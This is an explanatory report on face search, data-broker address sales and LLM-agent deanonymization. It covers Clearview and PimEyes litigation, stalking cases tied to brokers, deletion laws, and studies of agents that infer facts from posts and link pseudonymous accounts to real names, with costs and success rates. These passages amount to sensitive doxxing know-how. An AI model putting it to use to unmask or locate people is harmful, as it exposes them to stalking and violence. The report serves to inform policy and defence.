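American claimants have achieved more, mainly through Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). It requires private companies to inform people in writing and get their written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. A person whose rights a company has violated can sue it without waiting for a regulator. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), an opinion of the federal appeals court in Chicago, gives the damages as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal costs. A court can also order the company to stop the violation.

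Claimants who seek fixed damages don't have to prove how much a scan of their face harmed them, and their combined claims can exceed a company's value. Lawyers for the people suing Clearview valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 each, claims from 225,000 people, less than 2% of Illinois residents, would equal that value.

In 2024 Illinois reduced the sums people can recover by changing the law so that each person can recover only once from a company. Previously, each scan could count separately. A federal appeals court has since applied the change to older cases, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink.

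#### The ACLU settlement

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and groups that support survivors of sexual and domestic violence sued Clearview under BIPA in an Illinois state court. The May 2022 settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, which would mean getting consent from the people in the database. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out.

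Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. Claimants allege that Clearview also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. According to Hamilton, its customers since the settlement have been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

Clearview added blocks of its own for Illinois. It stopped clients searching any photograph with coordinates in the state, and stopped computing vectors for images whose metadata, server or web address pointed to Illinois, for example by containing the word "Chicago". The law protects people, but these blocks filter photographs by where they come from. They would exclude a tourist photographed in Chicago if the file kept its coordinates, and miss a Chicago resident whose picture is on a national social network without coordinates. Since few images carry coordinates, the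 blocks probably miss most pictures of the people they are meant to protect.

#### The class settlement

A federal panel consolidated eleven other lawsuits against Clearview in Chicago. The claimants wanted a large cash payment, but the mediator, a retired judge, attested that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. A win at trial might have bankrupted Clearview and left the claimants with a small fraction of the award.

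The lawyers therefore negotiated a share in the company. If Clearview were sold or listed on a stock exchange, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake, worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the claim or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and anyone else in the United States would get one. If every American were in the database and made a claim, someone in Illinois would receive about 71 cents at that valuation, someone in the other three states 36 cents, and everyone else 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. If one person in 100 claimed, the payments would be about $71, $36 and $7.

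Two class members objected that the Clearview settlement tied people's compensation to the growth of the business that had invaded their privacy. A bipartisan group of states supported them. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states argued the deal should bar Clearview from using class members' faces, or at least let everyone in the country opt out. None of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the settlement, and the lead lawyers had replaced all of them.

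The appeals court threw out the approval on 13 July 2026 for a narrower reason. Nobody had bargained solely for the people who would get one share, because everyone who accepted the ten-to-five-to-one split belonged to one of the favoured states. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or with letting Clearview's business continue unchanged. The parties must now negotiate again or go to trial.

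The opinion also shows how little protection most Americans have. Outside the four named states, the class relied on a claim of unjust enrichment, which the court called speculative. The judges noted that Clearview had scraped pictures already public on the internet, a fact that European regulators had treated as far less important. The objectors could not name a statute that the company's current practices clearly violated. When states such as California and Virginia passed new privacy laws, Clearview extended its opt-out to their residents.

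#### Defendants with money

BIPA has produced much larger payments from companies that can afford them. Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million. Apple may also have to pay. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 a judge refused to end a suit over the faceprints that iPhones compute to sort people's photographs, and held that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's.

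A proposed class action also targets an AI chatbot, Grok. According to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*, the suit alleges that Grok illegally collects biometric data from users who upload pictures of their faces for editing. If that claim succeeds, the developer of an AI agent that computes face vectors could be sued on similar grounds. The developer of an agent that only forwards a photograph to a face-search service would be harder to sue, since the service does the scanning.

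### PimEyes and the EU ban on scraping faces

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. "Untargeted" means that the software collects whatever faces it finds rather than pictures of particular people. This description appears to fit PimEyes closely. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers companies based outside the EU that offer their systems there. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

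Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), found PimEyes still operating in Germany in October 2026. A monthly subscription cost €32.90 and allowed up to 75 searches a day, or about 1.5 cents per search for a subscriber who used the full allowance for 30 days.

For most of that time Germany had no authority that could act. Each member state had to appoint one, and Germany did not appoint the Bundesnetzagentur, its regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks, until summer 2026. The agency told Koever that it had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may be investigating in private. It can investigate without a complaint, and it could demand documents from the company to establish whether the ban applies.

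PimEyes has two defences. Its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, told the same publication in 2022 that the human is the stalker, not the search engine. This argument concerns who is responsible for a harmful search, so it does little to counter a ban on how a company builds its database. PimEyes also says that it compares general visual features and does no biometric matching. If that were true, its index might not count as a face recognition database, and the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data might not apply either. Koever thinks that the service very probably uses the prohibited technology, but only a regulator with access to the software can determine whether it does.

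German data protection authorities could enforce the GDPR long before the AI Act. The authority in the state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes in December 2022 that could have led to a fine, but no fine is publicly known. In 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, announced a lawsuit against Hamburg's data protection authority. The club says biometric mass surveillance should no longer be tolerated and warns that PimEyes makes stalking and intimidation easier. Suing the regulator may be more practical than suing the company, because the regulator has a known address and has to obey a German court.

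Legal action against PimEyes has been harder. The company started in Poland and later moved to the Seychelles before Gobronidze, a Georgian, bought it. EU law still applies because PimEyes sells to people in the EU, but the moves left regulators without a local office to inspect or assets to seize.

### Why some cases got results

The ACLU settlement is the clearest success, but only partly because of the wording of the Illinois law. Clearview has its headquarters in New York and sells to American agencies, so if it broke the settlement, an American court could punish it and its customers would hear about it. The Italian and Greek regulators applied a stricter law to the same conduct without effect, because the company had nothing in either country that it was afraid to lose.

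Private rights to sue also helped, because BIPA lets the people affected bring a case even if a regulator decides it is too expensive or too difficult. The prospect of fees attracts lawyers, but they also need a defendant who can pay. A damages claim worked against Facebook, but against Clearview it mostly led to an argument over how to divide a company with little money.

The opt-outs in California and Virginia suggest that a company will often comply to keep a market. PimEyes has a market in Europe too, though it has no office there. Its subscribers pay in euros through payment companies that European regulators may have jurisdiction over. Pressure on those companies, or on the firms that host the site, might achieve more than another large fine against a company based abroad. It could also drive users to a copy of the service run by someone else, and regulators would then have to act again.

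### What the remedies do for someone being stalked

Restricting who may use a face-search service does the most to stop a stalker, because it protects even people who have never heard of the service. The ACLU settlement restricted access to Clearview, but it doesn't stop a stalker who works for a police force and has an account. It also doesn't apply to PimEyes, which the same person could search from home. Enforcing the AI Act's ban against PimEyes would remove that option for users in the EU, at least until another service replaced it.

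An opt-out can also prevent a search from succeeding, but the target has to know that the service exists, live in a place where the company offers the opt-out, and usually send in a photograph so that the company can find their face in the index. The request does not bind other services, and it leaves the original pictures online, where an agent may still find them by searching for the target's name.

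Fines go to governments, so they help a target only if they change what the company does. Damages come too late to keep an address secret, though they could pay for a move or a new lock. In *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), the UK Supreme Court is considering whether the harm in a data protection claim must pass a threshold of seriousness. The claimants are 432 current and former police officers whose pension statements went to out-of-date addresses. A threshold could make it harder to sue over a search that frightened someone but led to nothing worse.

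All of these routes are slow, while a face search takes seconds. The British case has lasted more than four years without a final ruling on the fine.

People's right under the GDPR to ask a company what data it holds about them is less familiar but might be more useful in an emergency. Clearview keeps every photograph that a client uploads, with the date and time of the search. A public face-search service that kept similar records could tell a person who fears a stalker whether and when someone had searched for their face. The company might refuse to name the user to protect that user's privacy. Police investigating the stalker could still ask for the name, but they would need the company to respond.

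## Data brokers and the step from a name to an address

Face search and deanonymization usually produce a name. Someone who wants to go to that person's home still needs an address, and in the United States the quickest source is often a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with.

### How a home address reaches the web

Most addresses come from records that people can't easily avoid. A county's property register names the owner of a house, and voter registration requires an address. Court files on divorces, debts and evictions often contain one too. Commercial files cover many people who own no home and don't vote, because subscriptions, deliveries and loan applications need an address. Credit reports begin with a credit header, which gives the person's name, address and Social Security number, and credit agencies have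 supplied it separately from the rest of the report.

Brokers copy or buy these records and work out which ones belong to the same person. For example, two records for a Maria Lopez might share a birth date, or the former address on one might match the current address on the other. The matching software sometimes merges two people into one profile or splits one person into two. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes how people-search sites then sell the linked records online for a few dollars or even cents, rarely with any serious check on the buyer.

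The trade extends well beyond people-search sites. When New Jersey police officers and others sued companies for sharing protected addresses and phone numbers, the defendants included the property site Zillow, the information company Thomson Reuters, publishers of voter records and sellers of mailing lists.

Many people-search sites publish a page for each person, and search engines index those pages. An AI agent that searches for a name and a town can therefore find the address in ordinary search results, and some chatbots have repeated broker data when users asked for it. The practical obscurity of paper records has mostly disappeared because, as Sherman points out, a broker's customer needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age to look someone up.

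### Why addresses come back after removal

Taking down a listing usually leaves its source in place. For example, the county still has the deed, so the broker may recreate the listing the next time it copies the county's register. To prevent that, the broker has to keep enough information about the person to recognize new records about them and leave them out. If it deleted everything, it wouldn't recognize the person the next time their record appeared.

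Even a broker that keeps such a list can miss a record with a married name, a new address or a misspelling. Brokers also sell data to one another, so a site that removed an address may later buy it from a company that never received the removal request.

Removing information from its original source doesn't remove the copies. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *How did shooter find Minnesota lawmakers’ homes?* (2025) notes that people-search sites keep information that was once public until they choose to delete it.

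### How well opt-outs and removal services work

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested seven paid removal services in 2024. It signed up four volunteers for each service, sent opt-out requests by hand for another four, and checked 13 people-search sites. Within four months, 117 of the 332 listings for the services' 28 customers, or 35%, were gone. Manual requests removed 70%. The two best services came close, at 68% and 65%, but most of the others did far worse. With only four people in each group, a difference of a few percentage points means little.

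Even a 70% success rate leaves most people with at least one listing online. The customers had about 12 listings each. If each removal request succeeds 70% of the time and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 12 listings disappear is 0.7¹², or 1.4%. For an even chance of removing all of them, each request would have to succeed about 94% of the time.

Partial removal works better against a searcher who gives up easily. About half the time, someone who checks two of those 12 sites and stops would find nothing. An agent can check all 12 with little extra effort, so partial removal protects people less as agents become common.

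Some brokers also make opting out needlessly hard. According to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), reporters found 35 brokers that had kept their deletion pages out of Google's results. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes a settlement with an Iowa broker that allegedly demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

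### What brokers contributed to three attacks

#### Amy Boyer, 1999

Liam Youens was stalking Amy Boyer, a 20-year-old woman in New Hampshire, and ordered information about her from Docusearch, an online investigation company. *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (Dalianis, 2003), a New Hampshire Supreme Court opinion, describes what he bought.

| Order | Price | What Docusearch supplied |
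|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | $20 | Birth dates of other people with the same name |
| Social Security number | $45 | The number, from a credit header |
| Workplace, first order | $109, refunded | Nothing |
| Workplace, second order | $109 | Work address |
| Location by Social Security number | $30 | Home address |

Youens already had Boyer's home address and had given it to Docusearch to help it find the right woman, but he didn't know where she worked. A subcontractor got her work address by phoning Boyer and lying about who was calling and why. Docusearch passed the address on to Youens, whose orders cost him $204 after the refund. Five weeks later, he shot Boyer dead as she left work, and then killed himself.

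Boyer's mother sued Docusearch for wrongful death and invasion of privacy, among other claims. The federal judge in *Remsburg v. Docusearch et al* (D.N.H. 2002) referred questions about state law to the New Hampshire Supreme Court, which held that brokers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people whose information they sell, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. It said this was especially true when the broker knows neither the client nor the client's purpose.

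But the court also held that a work address isn't private if the public can readily see where the person works. Boyer's estate therefore couldn't claim intrusion on her privacy over her work address, the one fact Youens had been missing, although it could sue over the deceptive phone call under consumer protection law.

#### The family of Judge Esther Salas, 2020

The evidence that a broker played a part is much weaker in the attack on the family of Esther Salas, a federal judge. In July 2020 a lawyer went to her New Jersey home, killed her son Daniel and badly wounded her husband. *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025), an order from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, says the lawyer had researched the address on the internet, but it doesn't name a broker.

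According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge targeted in shooting by misogynistic lawyer calls for more protection* (2020), Salas said in a video that companies sell personal details and that the attacker had "a complete dossier" on her family. This suggests that a data broker was involved but doesn't identify one. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) states as fact that the attacker used people-search sites, which goes further than the court's account.

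#### Minnesota legislators, 2025

On 14 June 2025 Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband. He also shot and wounded state senator John Hoffman and his wife. The FBI found notebooks in Boelter's car that listed 11 people-search sites. An expert on data brokers told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the evidence Boelter had used them was "overwhelming".

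At first it was unclear whether Boelter had found the addresses on people-finder websites, because the Minnesota Legislature's website had published lawmakers' addresses for years. MPR News' *Boelter pleads guilty in lawmaker attacks, agrees to two life sentences* (2026) reports that he later admitted in court to using people-finder sites to find the lawmakers' homes. The Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026) went ahead with state charges after his federal sentencing in July.

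The plea establishes that Boelter used brokers, but he might have found some of the addresses on the legislature's site without them. Conversely, Don Gemberling of the Minnesota Coalition on Government Information, a public records watchdog, told the Star Tribune that removing addresses from government sites "wouldn't change a thing" while private companies kept selling them.

Hortman and Hoffman were public officials, and their constituents had some interest in knowing that they lived in the district. Nobody has a comparable interest in a private individual's address, yet the same sites list addresses for officials and private individuals alike.

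### California's single deletion request

California's Delete Act lets residents ask every registered broker to delete their data with one free request. The state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on 1 January 2026. More than 325,000 people had signed up by July, when CalPrivacy published *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). By early October the total had passed 550,000, about 1.4% of Californians.

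A resident enters details such as a name, email address and phone number. DROP hashes these details into scrambled codes. Brokers hash their own records the same way and look for matches. A broker therefore learns who made a request only if it already has a matching record. It can also miss someone if it has their old phone number and the request gives only the new one.

Brokers have to check DROP at least once every 45 days. A broker that acquires someone's data again must delete it again in the next cycle, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here* explains. The broker also may not sell new information about that person. Repeating the deletion addresses the problem of listings that come back.

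Brokers' duties began on 1 August 2026. Only about 30% of registered brokers were processing requests in the first week, according to Clym, a compliance software company, which cites coverage by a privacy professionals' association. The other 70% may not have been breaking the law, since brokers are allowed 45 days between checks and could arguably have waited until mid-September.

CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) gives more encouraging figures for early October, when the platform covered more than 650 brokers. By then, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. But 100 brokers is only about 15% of those covered. Many of the others may hold nothing about the person, and some requests were probably still pending, because processing can take 90 days. The figures also count a marketing company's deletion of an email address the same as a people-search site's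 removal of a home address.

The exemption for publicly available information, including public records, is the biggest gap for someone trying to hide an address. Much of what people-search sites sell comes from these records, so a homeowner's address may stay online after a broker has deleted their phone number and data about their shopping habits.

Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* puts the fine for failing to process requests at $200 per day per consumer, so a broker that ignored requests from 1,000 people for 30 days could owe $6 million. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a much smaller fine of $36,400, which a Virginia broker agreed to pay for registering late. That equals 182 days at the $200 daily rate for that offence.

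CalPrivacy depends heavily on brokers to describe themselves honestly, and independent audits don't begin until 2028. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some brokers have filed incorrect details about what they collect and where they send it. A company that never registers may not receive the deletion requests.

### Daniel's Law and free speech

New Jersey's Daniel's Law, named after Judge Salas's son, protects people by occupation. It covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, along with immediate family who live with them. They can tell a company in writing to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. If it hasn't stopped after ten business days, they can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A teacher with a stalker isn't covered unless a close relative at the same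 address has or had one of those jobs.

People can also hand their claims to a company. Atlas Data Privacy, which sends removal notices for its subscribers and shares any damages with them, had about 19,000 subscribers by September 2025. A business that ignored one notice from each of them would owe at least $19 million.

Dozens of companies that Atlas sued replied that the law violates the First Amendment. They argue that publishing a true address is speech, and that a law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The companies concede that protecting officials is a compelling interest, but they say the law goes too far, partly because it seems to make a company pay even if it wasn't at fault.

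The Third Circuit asked New Jersey's highest court whether Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault. *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault* (Wildstein, 2026) reports that the court unanimously said yes on 12 August. Experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* think the ruling will probably end the law, but it is up to the Third Circuit to decide whether the law is constitutional. That court has let the cases continue in the meantime, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

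On 27 October 2026 another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law. The law let officials sue a company without first asking it to remove anything. Troutman Pepper Locke's *West Virginia’s Daniel’s Law Held Facially Unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the lower court had objected to this and to the lack of a requirement that the company knew it was doing wrong. *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026), by the press freedom group RCFP, adds that the law had no exemption for news reporting.

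New Jersey's law is easier to defend because a company can be liable only after it receives a notice. A broker that keeps showing an address after that can hardly say it didn't know about the request. But the Third Circuit worried that ten business days might be too short a time to comply, and that companies might, to be safe, take down more than the law requires. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that a federal trial court upheld the law in April as applied to fundraising organisations.

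The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, considers strict scrutiny inappropriate for all but a few hypothetical uses of Daniel's Law. Its brief in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025) argues that courts apply at most intermediate scrutiny to laws on the commercial disclosure of personal information. Under that test, a law can survive if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The choice of test also matters for private individuals, because laws that protect everyone will face the same challenge.

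Connecticut's new law lets consumers delete any online profile that contains their personal information, and Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech* reports that a group of people-search companies has sued over it. New Jersey's general broker law has been in force since June 2026, but Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* says that regulators have delayed broker registration until spring.

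### The abandoned federal rule and European law

No federal law gives Americans a general right to have brokers delete their addresses. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to treat more brokers as credit reporting agencies, which may sell reports only for purposes listed in law, such as lending and insurance. The proposal would have covered names, addresses and Social Security numbers taken from credit headers, which were the source of the Social Security number that Docusearch sold to Youens. It probably wouldn't have stopped a site from copying an address from a property register. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, after a change of administration.

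Under the GDPR, an address remains personal data even when it is public, so a broker needs a legal basis to collect and publish it. The broker must usually tell people that it has their data, and they can object or ask for erasure. These duties make it hard to run an American-style people-search site legally in most of Europe. The *Google Spain* ruling also lets people ask a search engine to remove a broker's page from the results for their name.

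Some European addresses are still available, however. Sweden has long allowed search sites with a publishing licence to show almost everyone's address, because its constitution gives these sites the same protection as the press. German registration offices will give a person's address to someone who can identify that person clearly enough, although people in danger can apply for a block. In the UK, councils sell an open version of the electoral register, which voters can opt out of. A broker with no office or assets in Europe can also ignore a European regulator, much as Clearview has done.

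### The industry's case and the reply

Brokers have legitimate customers. Banks compare an applicant's address with brokers' files to catch people using stolen identities. People filing lawsuits use brokers to find defendants who have moved and may not want to be found, because a court usually can't hear a case until someone has delivered the papers to the defendant. Brokers also help people trace lost relatives, heirs and old friends. Someone who has met a person on a dating site may look them up for safety before meeting face to face.

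Few of these uses require showing a home address to anyone who types in a name. A bank needs to know whether an applicant lives at the address on the form, and a broker can answer that with a yes or no. A process server can show a case number to get an address. A broker could forward a letter to a lost relative and let that person decide whether to reply.

Such checks would raise prices, and a determined liar would get past some of them. But they would also leave a record of who had asked, which might deter a stalker and would help the police. The New Hampshire court's duty of care also supports such checks, since a broker can hardly take reasonable care over a sale if it knows nothing about the buyer.

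The free speech argument against restricting data brokers is harder to answer. Journalists also publish true facts from public records, and a badly drafted law could prohibit a report that an official lives outside the district they represent. A law could exempt news reporting and still restrict the sale of addresses to anonymous customers, but it is unclear whether American courts would accept that distinction.

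### Do agents make brokers more dangerous or less necessary?

Agents probably make data brokers more dangerous at present. Broker pages often conflict, and a search may return five people with the same name and three addresses for each. An agent can compare the ages, relatives and dates on all those pages and pick the most likely current address. It may also be overconfident, because three sites that list the same address may all have copied the same old record.

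Agents can also work without brokers. Some counties let anyone search property records online, and an agent can combine a deed with a club newsletter, a planning objection or a photograph of the street. Docusearch took just over five weeks and a deceptive phone call to find Amy Boyer's workplace, but many people now list their employer on a public profile.

An agent is more likely to need a data broker to find a tenant's address than a homeowner's. A homeowner's address may be in a public register that the agent can search directly. A tenant's name usually isn't in the property register, and their address may exist only in commercial files that the agent can't open unless a broker publishes or sells them. Removing broker listings should therefore protect tenants more than homeowners.

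Removing data brokers protects people less as agents get better at finding addresses elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that brokers reveal an address 80% of the time and an agent can find it elsewhere 30% of the time. If the two are independent, the searcher succeeds 86% of the time with brokers and 30% without them. If the agent's success rate rises to 60%, the figures become 92% and 60%, so removing the brokers lowers the searcher's chances by 32 percentage points instead of 56.

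Deletion laws also depend on a company having a stored record to delete. An agent that works out addresses on demand may have none, so a request sent through DROP would find no match, and the agent could still work out the address the next day. Preventing that would take limits on what the agent will search for, or on what public registers show to someone who has only a name.

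## From pseudonymous writing to a real name

People-search sites need a name, which a pseudonymous account doesn't provide. Its posts may still contain enough facts to single out the writer. Until recently, though, connecting those facts to a person required either data in a convenient format or many hours of skilled work.

The best-known early attack used film ratings. Netflix had published subscribers' ratings without their names for a contest, the Netflix Prize. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could link one of those records to a public profile on the film site IMDb. Their method compares two records film by film, and films that few people have rated count for more. In a simple version, the score for a pair of records is

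score = 1/log n₁ + 1/log n₂ + … + 1/log nₖ

where k is the number of films that appear in both records, and each n is the number of people who rated that film. A film with 100 ratings adds 2.5 times as much as a film with 100,000. The attacker accepts the best-scoring record only if it scores high enough, and otherwise makes no guess.

Film ratings suit this method because every record has a title, a score and a date. Forum posts lack such fields, so Lermen and colleagues had a language model turn each Hacker News user's posts into a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. At 90% precision, the adapted method linked only 0.1% of the people sought to their accounts. A checklist leaves out most of what a human reader would notice, such as the same unusual anecdote appearing in two places.

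### What a posting history reveals

Language models can read the posts directly. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that works through a user's posts in small batches and keeps a running list of facts about the user. Separate agents plan the work, fetch posts, infer facts, and remove duplicates and contradictions. In one example, the system infers something about a user's height from a post wondering whether they would fit into a small sports car.

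AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 facts about each of 250 very active Reddit users. Fewer than 5% of them had posted an explicit identifier. More than half of the facts were sensitive but not directly identifying, such as health problems or family troubles. In a test on Twitter using GPT-4, the system spent about 30 seconds and $0.59 on each account, a task that would have taken a person about an hour.

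Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the Reddit facts and agreed with every one that the system had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. But they could only compare the facts with the posts, so they could not tell whether a user had lied. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on the Twitter accounts of public figures, academics and PhD students whose details were known, and 86% to 90% of the facts it inferred were right.

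To see whether inferred facts could lead to a name, Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users who seemed easiest to identify and filtered LinkedIn profiles by those facts. Fewer than five profiles remained for each user. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single profile, but the researchers couldn't check the match because they had no record of the user's real name. They also found that users who shared the most sensitive details tended to share fewer identifying ones, which gives them some protection.

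### An agent on the open web

Lermen and colleagues ran an agent on the open web to find the real names behind pseudonymous profiles. It cost $1 to $4 per profile, which works out to $1.50 to $6 for each correct name on Hacker News.

To check the agent's answers, the researchers needed accounts with known owners. They chose people who had revealed their identity, then used a model to remove their names, usernames and personal web addresses from the profiles. They left in employers, universities, places, hobbies and colleagues' names. The researchers did the same with two smaller groups from Reddit, and also tried the agent on interviews with speakers who really were anonymous.

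| People sought | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 25% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 27% |

Recall was low for the career-advice group, probably because many of its members wrote about software work in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project.

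The scientists had taken part in interviews about how they use AI, which Anthropic published after removing some details. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had described their past research. Such people are unusually easy to identify because a published paper may describe the same project under their name. Nobody outside Anthropic has the list of participants, so the researchers judged the matches by hand, and their count of nine correct names is a best estimate.

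### Matching accounts at scale

Lermen and colleagues built a second system to test thousands of accounts at once. It searches two collections of profiles for pairs that belong to the same person, without browsing the web.

A language model first condenses each account's posts into a short profile, with details such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby. Software turns each profile into a vector, as face search does with a face, and finds the nearest vectors in the other collection. A model then reads the closest 15 to 100 candidates and picks the best match. In some tests, it can also reject them all. Finally, the system scores its confidence in each match, and the researchers discard those below a threshold.

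Reading a shortlist helps because the right account is often near the top but not first. In one test, the right account had the nearest vector about 60% of the time and was among the nearest 15 about 80% of the time.

The researchers tested the system on three sets of profiles. The first test started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's Hacker News accounts, as a stalker or an employer might do to find out what a known person writes under a pseudonym. The second tried to match Reddit users' comments in the main film forum with their comments in smaller film forums. The third split Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and tried to match the two.

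| Test | People sought | Accounts in the pool | Recall of older method at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 99% precision | Recall with language models at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit comments a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

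The 45.1% may be too high, since another part of the paper gives 33% for the same pool and precision. The film test was much harder because the system received only opinions about films, and the two halves of an account shared an average of 2.5 films. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for accounts whose halves shared one film and 48% for those whose halves shared ten or more.

The paper's main result is a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision. At those rates, if 1,000 accounts all have a match in the pool, the system matches 680 correctly and about 76 wrongly (680/0.9 − 680), and gives no answer for the other 244.

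In the LinkedIn test, the system's recall, the share of people it matched correctly, was 68% with a pool of 1,000 accounts but only 55% with all 89,000. With the full pool, it made 552 right matches and 61 wrong ones per 1,000 people. Recall fell by about nine percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% in a pool of a million. The system used models from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

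A cautious searcher can avoid most of the errors. In the test with comments a year apart, a searcher working at 90% precision would make about 673 correct and 75 wrong matches per 1,000 people. At 99% precision, that falls to about 384 correct and 4 wrong.

### When most accounts have no match

In all these figures, every person sought has an account in the pool. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, however, and precision falls when a system looks for people it cannot find. Lermen and colleagues express precision as

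precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the pool. Among those people, r is the share the system matches correctly and w is the share it matches wrongly. Among people without a match, f is the share for whom the system proposes one.

Taking r as 68% and w as 7.6%, and supposing that f is 5%, a search for 10,000 people gives these results:

| People with a match in the pool | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
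|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,800 | 760 | 90% |
| 10% | 680 | 526 | 56% |
| 1% | 68 | 503 | 12% |

A searcher can offset some of this drop by raising the threshold. According to the paper, a version of the system still had a recall of about 9% at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because the researchers tested only 5,000 people without a match. To reach 90% precision, the system could wrongly match at most about one in a million such people, so the estimate implies that it wrongly matched none of the 5,000 at the chosen threshold. That result would also be consistent with a true error rate as high as 0.06%. At that rate, a search for a million people, 100 of whom had a match, might find nine of the 100 and wrongly match 600 others. The researchers warn that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare.

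### Interviews with known answers

Researchers can't tell how many real interviewees an agent has missed if they don't know who the interviewees are. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, solved this by creating interviews for people whose names they knew. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people say who they are and answer questions. They collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, then had a language model write an interview with each person about using AI at work. The interviews were meant to hint at employers, projects and publications without naming them, and reviewers removed direct identifiers that remained.

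The researchers asked models to identify each speaker, usually with up to ten web searches, and hid any results from r/IAmA. They tested 15 configurations, which differed in the model, its reasoning effort and whether it could search. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Two of the five used models that anyone can download and run. The five configurations averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview.

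These scores are generous because a model could suggest several people and was counted as correct if any of them was right. Only 18% to 45% of all the names suggested by the six strongest configurations with search were right. But the models also rated their confidence in each name, and 89% to 97% of the names they rated "high" or "very high" were right. A searcher could therefore keep the confident answers and ignore the rest. With Kimi K3, one of the strongest models, that would still leave answers for 39% of interviews.

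The confidence labels don't mean the same thing for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it rated its confidence "very high", but only 44% of the time when it rated it "high".

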